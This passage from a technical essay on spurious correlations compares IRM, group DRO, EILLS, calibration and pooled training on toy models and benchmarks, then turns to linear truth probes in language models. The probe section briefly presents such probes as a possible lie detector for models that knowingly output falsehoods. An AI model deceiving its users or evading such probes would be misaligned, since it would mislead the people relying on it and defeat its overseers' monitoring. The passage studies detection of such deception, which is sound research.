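minimise Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ·(slope of R_e(t·f) at t = 1)²].

For squared error, the slope is 2·mean(f·(f − Y)). If f = X1, then f − Y = −ε, which is uncorrelated with X1 in every domain, so the penalty is zero.

This test is weaker than it looks. For a predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the slope is zero in domain e if

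b²·V·s_e² + b·(2a − V)·s_e + a² + b² − a = 0,

where V is the variance of Y, here 1.5. If b is not zero, this is a quadratic equation in s_e, so at most two coefficients can satisfy it. With two domains, a predictor that uses X2 can therefore pass. For +1 and −1, the weights (0.75, 0.27) and (0.75, −0.27) both do. A third domain with a different coefficient would rule them out.

With two domains, IRM chooses the passing predictor with the lowest total error. Any passing predictor with a nonzero weight on X2 has a mean error of half the label's variance, V/2, which is 0.75 here. IRM therefore picks X1 if X1 explains more than half of the label's variance. If we raise the variance of ε to 2 and use the coefficients +1 and +0.5, the predictor with weights (1.02, 0.21) passes with a mean error of 1.5, while X1 has an error of 2, so IRM wrongly picks the predictor that uses X2. With equal mirror-image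 domains this cannot happen at any noise level, because no linear predictor has a lower mean error than X1.

With same-sign domains, the result also depends on the penalty weight λ. IRMv1 leaves some positive weight on X2 at any finite λ, about 0.04 at λ = 100. This is because the penalty and its gradient are both zero for the predictor that uses only X1, while adding a small positive weight on X2 still reduces the total error. With equal mirror-image domains, the X1-only predictor minimises both the error and the penalty, so the weight on X2 is exactly zero at every λ, including λ = 0, where IRMv1 is the same as pooled ERM.

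### Training on the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest error among the domains. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes it as preparing for the worst mixture of the training groups, which is always a single group. The guarantee covers mixtures of the training domains, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes, but not domains where the coefficient takes a new value.

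With coefficients of +1 and −1 and equal noise, group DRO and equal-share ERM give the same predictor, the invariant one. Its error is 0.5 in both domains, and every other predictor has a higher average error across the two. Since the larger of two errors is at least their average, every other predictor also has a higher worst-case error. This holds whatever each domain's share of the data, so group DRO gives the same predictor at 60/40 and 80/20.

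Group DRO fails when one domain has noisier labels. If ε has a variance of 0.5 in A and 2 in B, the invariant weights give errors of 0.5 and 2. Group DRO raises the error in A to lower the error in B, which leads to weights of 0.93 and −0.31 and an error of 1.10 in both domains. Pooled ERM, with a weight of −0.23 on X2, is closer to the invariant predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider a more general version that subtracts a baseline from each domain's error before taking the maximum. One baseline they mention is the variance of the label in that domain. Using it means maximising the smallest amount of variance explained in any domain. This fixes the example, because X1 explains a variance of 1 in both hospitals, and any linear predictor that explains more in one explains less in the other. But if X1 varied more in one hospital than in the other, it would explain different amounts and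 this fix could fail.

No baseline helps when the coefficients have the same sign. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' errors. Group DRO is thus pooled ERM with shares that depend on the errors instead of the dataset. With coefficients of +1 and +0.5, every weighted average of the covariances between X2 and ε is positive, so no choice of shares gives X2 zero weight. Group DRO gives the second domain a share of 1 and returns that domain's optimum, (0.89, 0.22).

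### Testing each feature separately

Fan and colleagues designed EILLS to recover the invariant weights in linear regression. For a vector of weights β, it minimises

Σ_e mean_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ · Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (mean_e[X_j·(Y − β·X)])².

The first term is the usual squared error. The second, multiplied by γ, penalizes any correlation between the prediction error and a feature with nonzero weight. The restriction to nonzero weights matters because the invariant predictor's error is ε, which correlates with X2 in each domain. EILLS does not penalize that correlation as long as X2 has zero weight.

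IRMv1 runs one test per domain on the prediction as a whole, while EILLS runs one per domain for every feature in use. Together, the EILLS tests require the weights to be the least-squares optimum for those features in each domain separately. The weights (0.75, 0.27) pass the IRMv1 test but fail the EILLS tests.

In the reversed case, X1 alone already has the lowest mean error, so EILLS selects it for any γ. In the same-sign case, EILLS selects X1 alone only when γ exceeds about 20, because the two domains' best predictors are so similar that using both features adds little penalty. Above that value, EILLS sets the weight on X2 to exactly zero, whereas under IRMv1 the weight only approaches zero.

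Fan and colleagues show how the required γ depends on the domains. In a two-feature version of this model, its square root scales with

|s₁ + s₂| / |s₁ − s₂|,

away from a special case discussed below. The numerator measures the bias that survives pooling, and the denominator measures how much the domains disagree. The ratio is 3 for +1 and +0.5, one third for +1 and −0.5, and zero for +1 and −1. A reversal therefore helps both kinds of method, since it shrinks what pooled ERM gets wrong and enlarges the disagreement that EILLS uses. But EILLS doesn't need a reversal. In Fan and colleagues' version of the cow example, backgrounds that match the animal 90% and 60% of the time are enough for a moderate γ, while 90% and 89% would require a much larger γ and more data.

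Their condition for EILLS to work, given unlimited data and a large enough γ, applies to every set of features that includes one whose covariance with ε does not cancel in the pool. The best linear predictor from each such set must differ between at least two domains. If every feature's covariance with ε cancels, there are no such sets, so the condition holds automatically, and pooled least squares is already right.

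The special case is a same-sign pair that violates this condition. With all variances equal to 1, the best weight on X2 alone is 2/3 whether s_e is +1 or +0.5. X2 therefore passes the test in both domains, and its mean error is 1, the same as for X1. Neither EILLS nor IRM favors X1, although the X2 rule would have an error of 6 in a domain with s_e = −1. In general, this happens when s₁·s₂ equals τ² divided by the variance of Y. That ratio is positive, so this cannot happen when the coefficients have opposite signs.

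Fan and colleagues simulated two domains with twelve candidate features, three of which cause the label and three of which are spuriously correlated with it in the pooled data. The squared distance between the pooled least-squares weights and the true weights stayed near 4 however much data they used. For EILLS, it was about 0.1 with 200 examples per domain and kept falling with more data. IRM's solution stayed close to the pooled one, even though the team had tuned its penalty using the true weights. A drawback of EILLS is that it searches over sets of features, which takes time exponential in the number of features. The team also tested an approximate version, which uses gradient descent, with 70 features. Both versions need each feature to be a separate column, which isn't the case in an image.

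### Calibration in every domain

Wald and colleagues test the predicted probabilities instead of the weights. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of being sick, 90% are sick. They require calibration in each domain separately. If 85% of those patients are sick in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is probably using a feature whose relationship to sickness differs between the hospitals.

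When hospitals with mark correlations of 0.8 and −0.4 were pooled equally, the classifier was equally accurate in both, but its probabilities were wrong in both. Checking calibration separately in each hospital would detect this problem, which comparing accuracy would miss. In the original two-hospital table, where the mark cancels completely, the classifier is calibrated in both hospitals and passes the check.

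Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives every patient the overall rate of disease is calibrated wherever that rate holds. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with accuracy. They propose using calibration to choose between trained models, to correct a model's outputs after training, or to define a penalty during training. For linear models with Gaussian features, they prove that a model calibrated in enough sufficiently varied domains must give zero weight to every spurious feature.

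For regression, they require the model to predict a variance as well as a mean, and both must be right in every domain. This rules out X2 in the special case above, where its error is 2/3 in one domain and 4/3 in the other, so no single variance fits both. More generally, if the label noise is equal in both domains, a linear predictor with a nonzero weight on X2 can match both the mean and the variance only if s_e is also the same in both.

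The stricter test also rejects X1, the invariant predictor, if the labels are noisier in one hospital, because the error of X1 then has a different variance there. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method, invariant causal prediction, which compares the whole distribution of the errors. Testing only the mean avoids this problem but can let a spurious predictor through, so the better test depends on whether the label noise is likely to differ between the domains.

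### A case where IRMv1 does worse than pooled training

Kamath and colleagues found that the weaker test can give poor results even in their model with two binary features. In the earlier example where pooled ERM follows the shape, shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every domain, while colour agrees in 80% of cases in the first training domain and 75% in the second. The table shows each method's predictions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its loss (half the squared error) in a test domain where colour agrees in only 10% of cases. "Exact linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 for a very large λ.

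| Method | Shape +1, colour +1 | Shape +1, colour −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Exact linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Exact linear IRM relies on colour more than pooled ERM does. Its predictor passes the test because two errors offset each other. In the first training domain, when shape and colour are both +1, the true mean of the label is 0.95 and the prediction is 0.96, which is slightly too high. When they conflict, the true mean is 0.38 and the prediction is 0.29, which is too low. The test averages f·(f − Y) over all the examples, and the errors cancel in that average in both domains. A calibration check would detect them because it tests each predicted value separately.

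Adding more domains of the same kind doesn't help. Write β for the share of cases in which colour disagrees with the label, p for the prediction when both features are +1 and q for the prediction when only shape is. The test then requires

(0.9 − 0.8β)·p² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·q² = (0.9 − β)·p + (β − 0.1)·q.

Both sides are linear in β, so values of p and q that satisfy the equation for two different βs satisfy it for every β. In the Gaussian regression, the corresponding equation was quadratic, and a third domain ruled out the unwanted predictors. Here, adding domains cannot rule them out, but it can change which of the passing predictors has the lowest error. Kamath and colleagues calculate that exact linear IRM picks the invariant predictor when the average β across the training domains is between 0.29 and 0.71.

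A reversal puts the average β in that range. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one domain and 20% in the other, the average is 0.5, and exact linear IRM and pooled ERM both return the invariant predictor. If colour agrees in 80% and 50% of cases instead, the average is 0.35, and exact linear IRM still finds the invariant predictor, while pooled ERM gives colour some weight. Exact linear IRM therefore works here even when the correlations only partly cancel, but it can do worse than pooled ERM when the domains are too similar.

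The exact version is also fragile with finite data. In another example with three domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error could. No useful predictor then passed the test in all three domains, and exact linear IRM predicted zero for every input. A finite λ makes this less severe, but they know of no principled way to choose one. Small changes in the data cause only small changes in pooled ERM's weights.

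IRM with the full constraint can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a set of domains with two invariant predictors, one using x1 and the other x2. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between domains. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

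### When the data can reveal the invariant feature

Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, calls its problem "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the possible domains and only finitely many examples from each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a spurious feature can look invariant if the training domains don't vary the right factor.

Zhou and colleagues study a linear Gaussian model nearly the same as the one used here, with many features. They prove that no amount of data identifies the invariant features if the spurious coefficients are identical in every domain. When the coefficients differ enough in every spurious direction, the data needed per domain scales with the inverse square of a measure of their separation. With one spurious feature, the separation is the difference between the largest and smallest coefficients, which is 2 for the reversed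 pair and 0.5 for the same-sign pair. By this scaling, a method that compares domains needs about 16 times as much data for the same-sign pair.

They also show that enough data may not suffice. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate sample, but any fast algorithm that did so would contradict an assumption about the hardness of a related problem. They don't derive that assumption from standard conjectures. The hardness also comes from finding a sparse predictive direction among many candidates, which by the same assumption would already be hard in a single domain. The spurious feature is easy to detect by comparing covariances. The theorem therefore limits what invariance methods can achieve, but the same obstacle applies to pooled ERM.

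In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on bird photographs, when all the training domains shared a strong link between bird and background, accuracy in the worst group was 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for group DRO. When they removed the shared link, the figures rose to 84%, 86% and 87%, so ERM gained the most. They call the second setting more diverse, but it also has a lower average spurious correlation. ERM's larger gain fits the analysis of pooled training, in which ERM's performance depends on that average.

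Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, asks which sets of features give the label the same whole conditional distribution in every domain. If no domain changes how the label arises from its causes, and the domains vary enough, these are exactly the sets that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. There are usually many such sets, because adding a feature that the label doesn't influence leaves the conditional distribution the same across domains. The smallest set contains only the direct causes.

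Patel separates two requirements in "vary enough": every set that includes an effect of the label must fail the test in some pair of domains, and so must every set that leaves out a cause. A sign reversal in X2 meets only the first requirement. In the two-domain example, X1 has the same distribution in A and B, so Y does too, and the empty set also passes the test. A method that looks for the smallest invariant set, or for the features that all invariant sets share, would therefore select no features. IRM and EILLS select X1 only because they also minimise the error. To learn from invariance alone that X1 matters, we would need domains in which its distribution differs, such as hospitals with different proportions of smokers.

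Testing for invariance in finite samples is also difficult. Patel tried two natural statistical tests that should wrongly reject an invariant set only 5% of the time. One did so 49% of the time and the other every time. A third design did better but still rejected too often.

### Telling the two apart by re-weighting

With equal mirror-image domains, pooled ERM and all of these methods return the same weights, so we can't tell from the fitted weights why the model ignores X2. We can find out by retraining with different shares of each domain. When domain A's share is 20%, 50% and 80%, pooled ERM gives X2 weights of −0.14, 0 and 0.14. The X2 weight is zero for every mix only if X2 and ε have zero covariance in each domain, in which case pooled ERM doesn't rely on cancellation between domains.

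IRM and EILLS test predictors in each domain separately, so changing each domain's share of the data doesn't change which predictors pass, but it can change which of them is selected. IRM normally counts every domain equally. If we instead weighted its errors by the domains' shares and took 90% of the data from A, it would select the weights (0.75, 0.27), with an error of 0.42, over X1, with an error of 0.5. A third domain with a different coefficient would prevent this. EILLS would still select X1, though it might need a larger γ.

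Group DRO needs a different check because it ignores the domains' shares of the data and so passes the re-weighting test. Its zero weight on X2 depends on the two domains being equally hard to predict. Adding noise to the labels in one domain moves that weight away from zero, even though the relation between X1 and the expected label stays the same.

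## Experiments with coloured digits and other benchmarks

Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST handwritten digits, is the standard test for methods meant to ignore spurious correlations. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that classifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. Each image also has one of two colours, one for each label. The colour doesn't match the label in 10% of images in the first training domain, 20% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

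In the binary model's terms, shape has a correlation of γ = 0.5 with the label. Colour's correlation with the label averages 0.7 across the training domains and reverses only in the test domain, where it is −0.8. The pooled optimum therefore follows colour, as it followed the mark in the pooled data from Hospitals A and D.

### Making colour useless in one domain

Zheng and Teng changed the second training domain so that colour disagreed with the label in 50% of cases instead of 20%. ERM's accuracy in the test domain rose from 28.3% to 49.5%, while its accuracy in the first training domain fell from 83.6% to 76.3%. They attribute this to the larger shift between the two training domains.

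A disagreement rate of 50% removes the correlation in that domain but doesn't reverse it. The average correlation over both domains falls from 0.7 to 0.4, which is enough to explain why ERM relies less on colour. The size of the shift between domains can't explain this, because ERM ignores domain labels. Since colour is binary, pooling equal amounts of data with rates of 10% and 50% gives the same dataset as pooling two identical domains with rates of 30%, with no shift between them.

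Zheng and Teng also raised the second domain's rate in steps of five percentage points. They write that the sweep ends at 55%, but the ten points in their figure match their tables only if the horizontal axis shows the difference from the first domain's 10%, which means the sweep ends at 65%. The table gives some of the results, with the average correlations added.

| Disagreement rate in second domain | Average correlation | Accuracy in first domain | Accuracy in test domain |
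|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 84% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.60 | 81% | 39% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 81% | 41% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 76% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.35 | 75% | 52% |
| 65% | 0.25 | 73% | 56% |

Only rates above 50% reverse the correlation within the training data, and the reversal is mild. Test accuracy rises steadily before and after 50%, and the change of sign has no special effect.

The theory of binary features predicts a sudden switch from colour to shape instead of a steady rise. If the model read the digits perfectly, the switch would come at an average correlation of 0.5. But Zheng and Teng used only a tenth of MNIST, about 6,000 training images, and a model they trained on greyscale versions was right about 65% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, which would put the switch at a rate of 60%. The results show no jump at either point, probably because some digits are easier to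 read than others, so the network can use shape for clear digits and colour for unclear ones.

A regression on the sweep estimates that each ten-point increase in the second domain's rate adds about six points of test accuracy. Because the first domain's rate never changed, the shift and the average rate rose together, so the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* separates the effect of the average disagreement rate between colour and label on Coloured MNIST from that of the gap between training domains, by varying each while keeping the other fixed. Test accuracy rose markedly once the average rate passed 25%, but a wider gap helped only a little. The label noise was also 25%, so colour becomes less reliable than shape above that rate. In a third test, the average disagreement rate stayed at 15% while the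 label noise increased, and accuracy dropped once the noise passed 15%. Both results agree with the switching threshold for pooled classifiers.

### Swapping the colours

To measure how much a trained model relies on colour, Zheng and Teng swapped the two colours in the test images. For images from the first domain, the swap lowered ERM's accuracy from 83.6% to 28.9% when the second domain's rate was 20%, and from 76.3% to 43.6% when it was 50%. They treat a change of more than 25 points as a sign of strong reliance on colour, which ERM exceeded in both cases. IRM's accuracy changed by 9.9 points when the rate was 50%.

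The swap adds less information than it seems to. Changing how often colour disagrees with the label from 10% to 90% recreates the original test domain, so accuracy after the swap (28.9%) is almost the same as in that domain (28.3%). Where colour was already random, the small change in ERM's accuracy, 3.7 points, does not show that the model ignored colour, because a model that used only colour would score about 50% both before and after the swap. Counting how many individual predictions change would be a better test of whether the model uses colour.

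If the digits are equally hard in the 10% and 90% domains, the results there also give a rough estimate of accuracy for each kind of image. With the original training data, ERM was right about 91% of the time when colour agreed with the label and 21% when it disagreed. With the 50% domain, the figures were about 80% and 46%. A model that ignored colour would be equally accurate in both cases. The gap shrank from about 70 points to 34, so making colour useless in one of the two training domains roughly halved ERM's reliance on it.

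### The argument from distribution shift

Zheng and Teng's theory begins with a regression like the linear Gaussian model, with a coefficient of +1 on the spurious feature in every domain. Let b be the variance of the label noise and c the variance of the noise in X2. In a single domain, the weight on X2 is b/(b + c), as in the earlier formula. For several domains, they take the average of this fraction. Pooling domains of equal size actually gives

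b̄ / (b̄ + c̄),

where b̄ and c̄ are the averages of b and c. If b is 1 in both of two domains and c is 1 in one and 9 in the other, averaging the fractions gives a weight of 0.30, while the pooled weight is 0.17.

The difference matters because the pooled weight depends on the average noise in X2, not on how much the noise varies. In their simulation, b is 1 and c takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in a set of three domains, or 1 to 30 in a set of thirty. ERM came closer to the true weights with thirty domains, which they attribute to the larger shift. The exact formula gives X2 a weight of 1/3 for the first set and 0.06 for the second. But thirty identical domains with c = 15.5 would also give 0.06, so the spurious feature lost weight because it was noisier on average.

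They also state a general theorem that puts an upper limit on the share of training domains where a learned model is far from the correct labelling rule. The limit falls as the domains become more different. The proof starts from Fano's lemma, a classical result that gives a minimum error rate for telling distributions apart. This minimum falls as the distributions become more different. The proof then treats the minimum as the average error, which turns a lower limit into an upper one. The theorem can't be right as stated, because it applies to any model, including one that is far from the correct rule in every domain.

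According to a separate proposition, ERM finds an invariant model when the causal relation between features and label is stable. The argument works if none of the features is an effect of the label. But in the paper's own regression example, X2 is an effect of the label, and ERM gives it a positive weight.

### Adding a domain with the opposite correlation

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) ran a more direct test in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. They name each domain by how often its colour matches the label, with a minus sign when the matching is reversed. Colour therefore agrees with the label in 90% of cases in the +90% domain and in 10% in the −90% domain. They held out each of the three standard domains in turn and trained on the other two.

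In two of these three runs, the correlation reverses between the training domains. When the test domain is +80%, the training domains are +90% and −90%, so their correlations are equal and opposite. ERM scored 72.8% there, close to the 75% limit for a model that uses only shape. When the test domain is +90%, the average training correlation is −0.1, and ERM scored 71.8%. ERM failed only in the usual arrangement, where both training correlations are positive and it scored 10.0%. Group DRO and IRM had almost the same results as ERM in all three runs, so using the domain labels did not help, even when ERM failed.

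Salaudeen and Koyejo then added a −80% domain to the original three. For comparison, they added a +70% domain instead. Each test domain in the table was absent from training, and the average correlations again follow from the disagreement rates.

| Training domains | Test domain | Average correlation | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90%, +80% | −90% | 0.70 | 26.5% | 26.0% | 51.0% |
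| +90%, +80%, +70% | −90% | 0.60 | 16.3% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| +90%, +80%, −80% | −90% | 0.27 | 52.6% | 71.4% | 51.7% |
| +90%, +80%, −90% | −80% | 0.20 | 64.2% | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| +90%, −80%, −90% | +80% | −0.20 | 67.0% | 71.7% | 56.6% |
| +80%, −80%, −90% | +90% | −0.27 | 58.4% | 69.7% | 56.7% |

Adding the −80% domain doubled ERM's accuracy in the −90% domain, while adding the +70% domain did not help. Partial cancellation between the training domains' colour correlations fits these results better than Salaudeen and Koyejo's explanation, which is that the correlation in the −80% domain carries over to the −90% domain. A model that had learned the −80% domain's colour rule would be right 90% of the time in the −90% domain, but ERM was right only 52.6% of the time. In the last four rows, most of the training data favours the opposite colour rule from the test domain, so any remaining reliance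 on colour lowers accuracy. ERM did better when the average correlation across the training domains was 0.2 in size than when it was 0.27.

ERM still scores well below 75% in these rows, although the average correlation is far below the threshold of 0.5. Group DRO comes much closer to 75%. It can give extra weight to the domain whose correlation has the less common sign, so the correlations cancel more completely. With the +70% domain, where no reweighting can cancel the correlations, it reached only 36.4%. IRM scores near 50% in most rows, which is no better than guessing, so its similar scores across domains are not a success.

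The results in the table also depend on how the team chose each model's settings. They used held-out data from the test domain, which a real user would not have, whereas for the earlier three-domain results they used held-out data from the training domains. The choice made a large difference for the −90% domain, where switching from training-domain to test-domain data raised ERM's score from 10.0% to 26.5% and IRM's from 10.0% to 51.0%. When colour predicts the label in all the training domains, models that use colour score well on validation data from those domains. They lose this advantage when the colour correlations cancel across the training domains, so cancellation helps with choosing a model as well as with fitting it.

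Selecting models on test data doesn't always give better results. ERM's accuracy in the +80% domain was 72.8% when the team selected models on training data and 66.3% when it selected them on test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose test suite the team adapted, warn that selection on the test domain can give pessimistic results, because their rules limit how many models can be compared and forbid stopping training early. Differences of a few points between the two sets of results therefore mean little.

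Salaudeen and Koyejo tried a similar reversal with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The task was to distinguish "urban" subjects, such as dogs and houses, from "non-urban" ones, such as giraffes. In one domain the urban subjects were cartoons and the non-urban ones were paintings, and a second domain reversed the styles. A third domain contained photographs of both. ERM classified 97.6% of the photographs correctly after training on the two opposite domains. When it was trained on photographs and one of the opposite domains, its accuracy on the other was 31.2% or 42.8%, depending on which was held out.

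The low scores show that ERM learned to use the style when nothing in training contradicted it. The high score is weaker evidence of cancellation, because photographs don't contain the misleading styles. ERM also does well on photographs in the ordinary version of PACS, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 97.8%.

### Patient records and text

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* used records from intensive care units in four US regions to predict whether patients would die in hospital. The team added an artificial feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped, and trained on three regions with different flip rates. In the fourth region, 90% of the values were flipped. The scores below are for ERM with settings chosen on the training regions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients.

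| Flip rates in the training regions | Reversal within training | ERM's score in the test region |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | no | 0.305 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | no | 0.694 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | yes, weak | 0.865 |
| no added feature | – | 0.879 |

In the 40/50/60 setting, ERM did almost as well as if the feature had not been there, and the seven methods that use domain labels scored between 0.845 and 0.872. This agrees with the account based on averages, but the case is easy because the feature is right only 60% of the time even in the region where it is most useful. A model trained on that region alone would gain little from relying on it. A harder test would use flip rates such as 10% and 90% in training.

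Another result from this study seems to favour the explanation by shift. The team added noise to patients' admission weights, with a mean that depended on the outcome and the region. When the regions' coefficients were further apart but had the same middle value, ERM's score in the test region rose from 0.388 to 0.556. For a continuous feature, unlike a binary one, such variation changes the pooled data even if the average stays the same. It adds noise to the feature, which lowers the weight the model gives it. The weighted average may also have fallen. The Midwest supplied 61% of the training patients, and if the regions received their coefficients in the order the study lists them, it had the lowest one, which widening the gap would have lowered further.

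*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* studies text classifiers when the correlation reverses only at test time. In its simplest set-up, an inserted marker word agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. ERM scored 11.7% on book reviews, 41.7% on news articles and 14.7% on film descriptions, while IRM scored 67.2%, 79.8% and 72.8%. These results show how well IRM can work when pooling offers no protection, but they don't test what ERM does when the marker's correlations cancel.

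The study also tested classifiers on real biographies. The task was to tell two professions apart, with gender as the spurious feature. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, but never in the test set. ERM's accuracy averaged 28.3% for pairs of similar professions and 58.4% for pairs of very different ones, and ranged from 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals to 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. The correlation with gender was equally strong in all the pairs, so the difference probably comes from how easily the rest of the text identifies the profession. A classifier depends less on gender to tell rappers from paralegals. In the binary model, more informative text corresponds to a higher γ, which lets a classifier tolerate a stronger average spurious correlation.

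In these experiments, IRM's accuracy tended to rise when the team increased the difference between the training environments while keeping the marker word's average agreement at 85%. This is expected, since IRM works by comparing environments.

### What an average can hide

ERM performs well on standard benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, holding out one domain at a time, and found that a carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the specialised methods of the time. Its average accuracy on ordinary PACS was 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* also found that none of the specialised methods consistently did better than ERM on chest X-rays.

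The benchmarks give little evidence that spurious correlations often cancel in real training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. If a style or camera angle is unrelated to the label in every domain, ERM can do well without any cancellation.

Average accuracy can also hide a harmful spurious correlation. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a new domain, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the test data where this relationship is reversed.

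For example, suppose a test set has 100 images, and a weak model correctly classifies 49 of the first 70 and 9 of the other 30. A model that is better on the training distribution correctly classifies 45 of the first 70 and 27 of the other 30. Overall accuracy rises from 58% to 72%, but accuracy on the first 70 images falls from 70% to 64%.

To find such subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many different architectures, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on the training distribution. They measured the final correlations on models they had not used in the search.

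| Dataset | Full test set | Correlation | Selected subset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 |

Random subsets of 50,000 X-rays kept the positive correlation of 0.85, so the reversal does not come from using fewer images. Difficulty alone does not explain it either, because the correlation was usually near zero on small sets of the images that the models most often got wrong. The X-ray result held, though with a weaker correlation, when the team chose the subset with one family of architectures and tested it with another.

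The size of a subset is harder to interpret. If every model classifies an image correctly, adding that image to the subset raises all the accuracies almost equally and hardly changes the correlation. A subset of 50,000 X-rays can therefore have a strongly negative correlation even if better models do worse on only a small part of it. Wrong labels could also make the correlation negative, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the selected X-rays differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in some diagnoses, but these differences don't identify the feature that misled the models.

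Even so, the result limits what can be concluded about ERM from a good average. A spurious feature that helps on most of a test set and harms on the rest can raise overall accuracy, just as it can lower the average training loss. In ordinary benchmarks, ERM may do well because the correlations cancelled during training, because they hold in the test domain too, or because the domains never differed in this respect. These explanations lead to different expectations for the next domain. Researchers can tell them apart in Coloured MNIST because they know each image's colour and can compare accuracy on images where colour agrees with the label and images where it doesn't. For most real datasets, nobody has recorded the features needed for this comparison.

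## A case in language models: truth probes and negated statements

In text, a reversal is easy to record because the single word "not" can produce it. Adding "not" to a simple statement flips whether it is true and changes little else. Researchers who look for signs of truth inside language models have had trouble with this word, in the same pattern as in the example of the two mirror-image hospitals.

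### How a truth probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. Training the probe does not change the language model.

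To build a truth probe, researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They usually record the activations at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They fit a classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. Its weights form a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score is its position along that direction.

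Truth probes are of practical interest mainly because they might detect lying, which *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) defines as knowingly outputting false statements. If a model's activations differ between statements it treats as true and those it treats as false, a probe could flag a lie even when the text is convincing. But the probe has to work on statements unlike those in its training data, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) notes that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not".

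### Two directions, one of which reverses

Bürger and colleagues explain this failure with two directions in the activations. Let Y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model is

activations = μ + Y·t_G + p·Y·t_P + noise,

where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement. The polarity direction t_P separates them in affirmative statements and does the opposite in negated ones.

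| Statement | Truth Y | Polarity p | p·Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So t_P may just record whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature of this kind and call it "close association".

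In the classification model, affirmative and negated statements are the two domains. The position along t_G is X1, and the position along t_P is X2, whose coefficient s_e is +1 in one domain and −1 in the other.

The simplest probe is the difference in means, which points from the average false statement to the average true one. Up to a factor of 2, affirmative statements give the direction t_G + t_P and negated ones give t_G − t_P. If we apply the affirmative probe to negated statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false ones is proportional to

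(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe therefore ranks false negated statements above true ones whenever t_P is longer than t_G, and it does no better than chance when the two have equal length. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives t_G alone, because the two copies of t_P cancel, as X2 did in the pooled optimum.

A probe along t_G can still respond to t_P if the two directions are not perpendicular. Its scores then separate true from false more widely for one kind of statement than for the other. Marks and Tegmark describe a similar problem for any second feature that is not perpendicular to truth. Logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to reduce the interference, so the probe may classify well without pointing along the truth direction.

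The word "not" is an obvious domain cue. A linear probe can't use it, for the same reason a linear model couldn't use the hospitals' image style, but the language model can, and its later layers seem to do something like this.

### How the balance changes from layer to layer

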